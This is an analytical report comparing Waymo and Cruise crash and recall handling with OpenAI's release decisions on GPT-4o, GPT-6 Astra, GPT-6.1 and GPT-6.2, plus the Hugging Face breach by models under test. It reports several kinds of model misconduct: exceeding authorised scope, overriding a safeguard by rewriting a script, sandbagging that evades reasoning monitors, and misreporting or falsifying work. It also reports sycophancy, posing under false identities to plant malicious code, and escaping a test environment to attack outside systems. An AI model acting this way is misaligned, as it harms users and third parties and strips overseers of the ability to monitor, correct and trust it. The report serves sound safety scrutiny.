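On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. The car passed close to the children in front of the bus and went down the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Given how far the fleet was driving, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

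Waymo explained the cause in December, in its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has a feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had run for some time without causing this problem, until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

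The August release had presumably passed a readiness review, which is meant to catch this kind of fault, where a change in one part of the software upsets another. Outsiders cannot tell whether that release's road-rule tests included a car waiting beside a bus long enough for its software to determine that it was in the way.

Monitoring after release worked better, but slowly. Waymo's staff traced the fault in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The new software reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

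Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is fewer than one citation per million miles, and because nobody was hurt, the incidents did not affect the injury figures. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's statement at the time, which cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That figure may well be right, but it doesn't make it acceptable to drive past a school bus while children are getting off.

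The fix did not satisfy the school district in Austin, Texas. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote that it had recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo gave assurances that updated software would solve the problem. In one case a student was still in the road. The district wanted the cars to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or intended to.

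Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, after the fix had reached the whole fleet. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

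This failure was different but had the same result. The November software may have fixed the fault it targeted, but a car could still pass a bus because a person gave it a wrong answer. A review of the software alone would miss that human error.

When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal. The total number of incidents is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed and has yet to determine what caused the later incidents.

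### A power cut and closed freeways

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stopped many Waymo cars at once. Waymo's reviewers consider cars that block the road, but mileage is a poor guide to an event like this. The 3/*n* rule assumes that every mile is a separate trial, whereas a power cut tests the whole fleet at the same time. The relevant *n* is the number of large power cuts the fleet has been through. If the fleet had handled two without trouble, the chance of trouble in the next could still be as high as 78%, even with millions of ordinary miles in between, because a fleet with a 22% chance of handling each one would handle two in a row about 5% of the time.

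In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In May, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo issued a recall in June after some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to NHTSA's notice, the cars could continue at speed once inside.

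On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, and one for cars that mishandle intersections where a person is directing traffic. For the second, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers puts the number recalled at 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871.

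California had taken the cars off its freeways a few days earlier. According to The Machine Record, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. But the November recall looks a lot like the one in June, and this is the second time a problem has come back after a Waymo recall. The first involved school buses.

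Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has not driven enough miles on freeways. When Waymo expanded onto freeways, its evidence for an 82% reduction in injuries therefore came only from surface streets.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her. The human driver fled. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came with a partly redacted technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the report and the analysis.

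The pedestrian had stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. She first crossed the robotaxi's lane, which took 2.6 seconds. During that time the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down in that situation.

Oncoming traffic then made the pedestrian stop in the next lane, in front of a Nissan. The robotaxi's predictions of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for possible collisions between other road users. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph.

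The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If it had braked at once, it would have missed her. Instead it sped up slightly, sent the command to brake a quarter of a second before impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was following its routine for pulling out of traffic. The car dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, although one of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

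Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the Cruise robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Koopman calls this only narrowly true, since driverless cars will constantly have to deal with other people's mistakes. Even the technical analysis acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. The analysis found no hardware or software faults, which makes this the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

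### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise had a plan for responding to crashes, but its staff set the plan aside as "too manually intensive" and focused on the media coverage. Remote assistance contractors had seen and heard the crash, but the company at first classified it as a minor collision. A message confirming that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath did not reach the crisis team until 3:45 the next morning.

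By the time Cruise met its regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including the chief executive. City officials saw the full video and discussed it with Cruise. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. NHTSA received the full video, but Cruise didn't play all of it or mention the dragging when they met. Journalists saw a version that ended at impact. Two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission in the first report to a paralegal working with little oversight, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that didn't mention it.

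The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and finally reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce. It also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

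Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. It called the suspension a "proverbial self-inflicted wound". The firm did not interview DMV staff, and safety engineering was outside the scope of its review. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company was trying to win back its regulators' trust.

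Cruise also kept its other cars running after the crash. The chief executive justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. That record was not obviously good, since *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that driverless Cruise cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than driverless Waymo cars, although both had driven only short distances. Even a good overall record would not have shown that the next Cruise car to hit someone would stay stopped afterward.

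### Car, criteria and company

In both the Waymo bus fault and the Cruise dragging, the car moved because its designers had programmed it not to obstruct other people. Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis, including a line of Cruise cars that blocked streets in the North Beach district, may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. He would have had the car wait briefly for remote staff. A company that sets a stricter limit on blocking roads may therefore create a new danger, which reviewers could easily miss if they judge each criterion separately.

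Nobody outside Cruise knows exactly which criteria it applied before release, but later explanations suggest that it lacked a fixed standard. Koopman shows that the basis of comparison kept changing in the technical analysis. The car was credited with superhuman confidence when it accelerated towards a pedestrian, compared with an ordinary human when it braked late, and treated as an immature machine when it lost track of her. A standard set in advance would have prevented these changes. Cruise staff also called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such a collision. Engineers who think that way while listing hazards will not write a test for the scenario.

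The choice of test also matters. Collision avoidance tests measure whether the car hits someone and how hard. A simulation that ends at the collision would not have included the dragging, which began after the impact.

Outside approval did not make up for these gaps. The DMV had allowed Cruise to operate without safety drivers, and California's utilities commission had allowed it to charge for rides. In August 2023, a week after the commission's latest approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The DMV asked the company to scale back. Koopman concludes that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, and that it had ample warning because its cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews. He had the benefit of hindsight, but those incidents happened before the crash.

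Better software would not have fixed the failures inside the company, so they need separate treatment. Waymo and Cruise both had staff who could see what their cars had done. At Waymo, that information reached a committee that could order a fix, although the fix took weeks and the school district had reason to doubt it. At Cruise, hours passed before the people handling the crisis learned what the remote contractors knew, and managers then failed to tell the regulators who needed the information.

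None of these cars was operating outside the conditions its company had chosen. The Cruise car was driving below the 25 mph speed limit on a city street. The Waymo car in Austin encountered the school bus in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. An operational design domain can keep a car out of snow, but it can't prevent a pedestrian from landing in front of it or a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer.

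## Three OpenAI release decisions, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI decides on releases much as Waymo does. Its own staff test each new version, and its own executives approve or reject it. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, although it had given the model its highest danger rating for cyberattacks. Later that month, it decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more likely to exceed its instructions and to misreport what it had done.

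### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its rules in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement.

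Each category has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

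A car that misses one of Waymo's targets may not be ready for the road, but a model that reaches one of these capability thresholds can still go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't give a numerical definition of that acceptance criterion.

People therefore have to judge whether a release meets it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Waymo's Safety Board decides on releases itself, whereas OpenAI's executives can overrule their advisory group.

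In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had briefly paused some training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework and covers training as well as release. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), describe the change as a rewrite. OpenAI gave no completion date. It released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after the announcement under the existing framework, and its ratings in November still used the same categories and levels.

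It is also unclear who now does the work behind the ratings. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and the newspaper did not withdraw its report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that separate leaders now handle biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

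The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team, but the arrangement also matters. The Next Web points out that specialists who work beside the engineers may get their warnings acted on more easily, but that no single team may then have a complete view. Waymo also has specialists for each method, and a committee brings their results together. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would do this.

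### GPT-4o and the missing test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and newer data, but it also made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

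Before the launch, the update had done well in offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, and in trials with a small share of real users. But some of the expert testers who try out each new model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than these testers' concerns and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

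None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the update had no sycophancy target to meet. The user trials could not fill that gap, because people often enjoy being agreed with. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can also reward flattery. If a company measures quality by user approval, its scores may rise as sycophancy gets worse.

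The expert testers had better evidence because they judged actual conversations, but even they mostly worried about the model's tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, did not help either, because one flattering conversation falls far short of its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI recovered quickly. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. They could do this because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The company's explanation does not name the people who approved the launch or give the test scores, but it openly describes the order of events and the warning the company overruled.

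OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. The behaviour approval was the most important change because it meant that bad behaviour could stop a launch even if the model had reached no capability threshold. About 17 months later, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on such grounds.

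### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September it was confident that Astra had reached the threshold. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes the evidence for the rating. Part of that evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

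Individual attacks provided the more persuasive evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised the attempt but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, although the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

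A few such successes can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a long run of failures cannot rule one out. With Astra's help, the security company Irregular found many serious flaws and solved 86 of its 226 challenges, up from 34 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. However, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, which seems the right way to resolve the doubt.

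The biological assessment relied more on numbers. OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge with reference scores, most of them based on human experts' performance. Astra exceeded three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High. It fell short on all four tests for the Critical level, but three of those tests were new, and OpenAI described their pass marks as preliminary. Its staff had set these marks before the release, but had much less experience with them than engineers have with crash rates.

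To release a Critical model, OpenAI had to guard against misuse and against harmful actions the model might take unprompted. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers check conversations for misuse and can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Four outside companies attacked the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

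Another system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. It runs alongside the model, so harm may occur before it intervenes. For some requests from outside software, it can raise an alert but not stop the work.

OpenAI also released Astra's abilities in stages. The public got the model with full safeguards, and only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known type of flaw, and with Daybreak Blue access it completed 92%.

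These access levels partly serve as an operational design domain, since the same model may do different things for different users. But a car can determine its location fairly reliably, whereas OpenAI's classifiers have to infer a request's purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that a user could split an attack into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts.

According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report. The system card summarizes that report and omits details that might help attackers, so outsiders can read many of the test results but cannot see how the group weighed them or whether anyone objected.

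### A simulation on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI ran a simulation, similar to Waymo's replayed drives, to predict how Astra would behave in ordinary use. Staff took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete it. Another model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

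Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra's rate was 53% lower. Both counts are small for such a large test. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks behaviour that forms part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, ten million similar tasks would produce about 550 such events. This limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that future tasks resemble past ones.

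OpenAI's employees are probably not typical users, and OpenAI considers the simulation better evidence about internal use than about the public release. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When staff excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra's advantage remained, at about 57%.

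OpenAI also describes some of the flagged cases. One user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an emergency change deployed from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the script to allow an exception and tried again.

In the second case, Astra overrode a safety control to finish a job, which an event-level review might well treat as grounds for refusing release. OpenAI published the case and released the model. Its staff may have judged that such cases were rare and that monitoring would catch enough of them, but the system card does not explain how much weight they gave to any single case.

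Other tests also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly with the usual safeguards switched off.

| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by the automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems planted as a temptation | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with OpenAI's rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
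| Received a flag at level 3 or above in the coding simulation | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The results are encouraging, but OpenAI's standard of comparison is weak. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers as well as earlier software, whereas OpenAI compares Astra mainly with a model that attacked forbidden systems in more than half of one set of tests. A model can improve greatly on that record and still behave in ways no employer would accept from an engineer.

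The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the improvements are very large in tests with planted temptations but much smaller in realistic office work and coding. It argues that this is what one would expect if OpenAI had trained away particular faults and left the underlying tendency in place. The post overstates part of its case by describing minor flags as almost equally common in both models, when the system card gives 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

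OpenAI added a partial answer to the system card on 9 September. Staff had created several of the tests after Astra's training was complete, and they had not built training exercises to match the planted-temptation test, but they had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. These details make it less likely that Astra had simply rehearsed the tests, but they do not establish how far its good behaviour extends. OpenAI also added a warning that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

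### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors read this for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors became less effective with Astra because the model often wrote less, and what it wrote contained less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI released a model that behaved better in most of its tests but was harder to monitor.

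Astra also had much more control over its written reasoning. Testers gave it instructions about the form of that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep incriminating content out of it.

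To test whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in an exam on dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which could also see the answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly tried to underperform.

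This matters for the whole review because most of the other evidence comes from tests. The system card contains no sign that Astra underperformed without being told to. But a low score on a test of biological design, for example, is less reassuring if the model could have underperformed on purpose without being noticed. Collision tests don't have this problem, because a car has no plausible way to perform badly on purpose to influence the reviewers.

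Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still caught every successful attack on the planted systems. Astra also could not hide long calculations inside unrelated text, which suggests that it would struggle to conceal a complicated plan. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong essay, calls OpenAI's confidence on this last point unjustified and treats some of the apparent improvements in behaviour as possible warning signs.

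OpenAI approved the release because Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. It said it would not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not publish the limit. A number fixed in advance would be especially useful here, because each new model may bring another small loss that seems tolerable compared with the previous model.

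### The UK institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on the restriction that OpenAI had found it very good at respecting. AISI staff gave the model difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other models simulated every website and tool, so no real system was at risk.

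Astra sometimes created false identities, made useful contributions to open-source software to win the developers' trust, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. According to the system card, it did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Clear instructions reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, but people do not always write clear instructions. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning always discussed what the exercise allowed, so the problem was not simply a failure to consider its limits. It often asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

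The institute was cautious about applying these results to real use. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes identified actual mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But the institute did not dismiss the problem, because models from other companies had mistaken real environments for simulations and then exceeded their limits. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

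On 28 September AISI reported in its own account that Astra made these unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's tests had suggested the opposite. Both findings can be correct, because the tests used different temptations and instructions, but the conflict weakens any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of all samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that judgement, but it means the release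 decision depends more on OpenAI's own tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks a model completes without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

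Jain, the head of safety, gave more specific reasons. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions honestly. These faults are worse together, because the user may be able to repair the damage if a model exceeds its instructions and says so, but not if its report is misleading.

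Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI relied on aggregate evidence, since a model does worse on an evaluation when its failure rate rises. Press accounts also describe individual kinds of behaviour, including attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI seems to have had the criteria beforehand, because it had used tests of scope and honesty for GPT-6 Astra and had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Jain's explanation does not show whether staff had set a limit in advance or decided after seeing the results that the regression was too large.

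OpenAI released the previous model, which had Critical cyber capability, because it judged the safeguards adequate, but refused to release the next one because its behaviour had become worse. This fits the framework, in which reaching a capability threshold requires safeguards but does not forbid release. It also suggests that OpenAI now requires a new model to behave at least as well as the last one on some tests. Waymo is more flexible, at least in the pedestrian case that Kusano and colleagues described, where reviewers examined the additional simulated collisions and accepted them.

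A rule that a new release must not be worse than the last one is easy to apply and hard to dispute when a launch date is close. But it makes the last release the standard, whatever that release's faults. GPT-6 Astra also exceeded its authority and sometimes misreported its work, though it did both less often than GPT-6.1 Astra.

One reaction to the cancellation compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well when a user gives a model access to email or company servers, because good behavior on average will not undo the one time it exceeds a limit. It also applies to the model OpenAI had already released. A car company would be expected to repair the brakes before selling the car, but every current model sometimes fails to stop when it should, so OpenAI has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and how much other safeguards can compensate.

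In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company could apparently make it alone. Executives who can refuse to release a dangerous model can also approve one, and the public has to trust them either way. The objection also applies to Waymo's Safety Board, though state regulators can order Waymo's cars off the road.

The public learned less from this refusal than from the earlier approval. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) and most other accounts relied on reports in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. A released model comes with a long system card, but the only public record of a cancelled one may be a few statements to reporters. Yet details of a failed review would be at least as useful to outsiders, since they would show what standard the model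 had to meet. They might also show whether staff could keep using the model internally, which a decision against public release does not settle.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, seven weeks after rejecting GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra reached paying ChatGPT users, Codex and the API on the same day. The September rejection evidently did not stop the whole 6.1 generation, because *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions the prices customers had been paying for GPT-6.1 Sol.

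EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. In the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the new system card, includes a section heading on threat modelling for self-improvement. The threat modelling in the GPT-6 Astra card had covered only biological, chemical and cyber threats.

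OpenAI also tightened its cyber safeguards. It warned that they might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which, judging by its name, appears to concern whether a model is honest when something prevents it from finishing a task. That would be close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

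None of these changes explains by itself why GPT-6.2 was acceptable when GPT-6.1 was not. Stricter cyber safeguards do not make a model report its work honestly, and a higher self-improvement rating is a reason for more caution. The most relevant evidence would be GPT-6.2's results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with both earlier models' results. Improving on GPT-6.1 alone would be weak evidence that GPT-6.2 was fit for release, because OpenAI had already judged GPT-6.1 unfit.

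The Critical rating had also become more common. In August, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its first Critical model while it strengthened the safeguards. On 22 September, it rated the smaller GPT-6 Sol only High for cyber capability. Eight weeks later, it rated both new models Critical, including the one it recommended for everyday work.

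## Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

Before OpenAI made its release decisions on the Astra models, other models had already caused harm during one of its internal tests. On 21 July 2026, the company disclosed that models under evaluation had left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. A review of whether customers should have either model would not have covered the internal test during which the harm occurred.

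Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the weeks before the attack, largely from details OpenAI had released. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through a channel they hadn't been given, but nobody understood the significance of this. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

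About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the breach and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

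Staff therefore had at least two chances to stop, on 27 June and again before they resumed on 7 July. Both decisions concerned residual risk and came after signs that the isolation was failing. A limit fixed in advance, such as ending the test at the first unauthorised contact between agents, would have made it much harder to continue.

### Whether OpenAI should already have stopped

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does require the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The requirement for safeguards during development applies "irrespective of deployment plans", so it covers unreleased models.

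Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed that line. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have adequate safeguards before it went further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models qualified because they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

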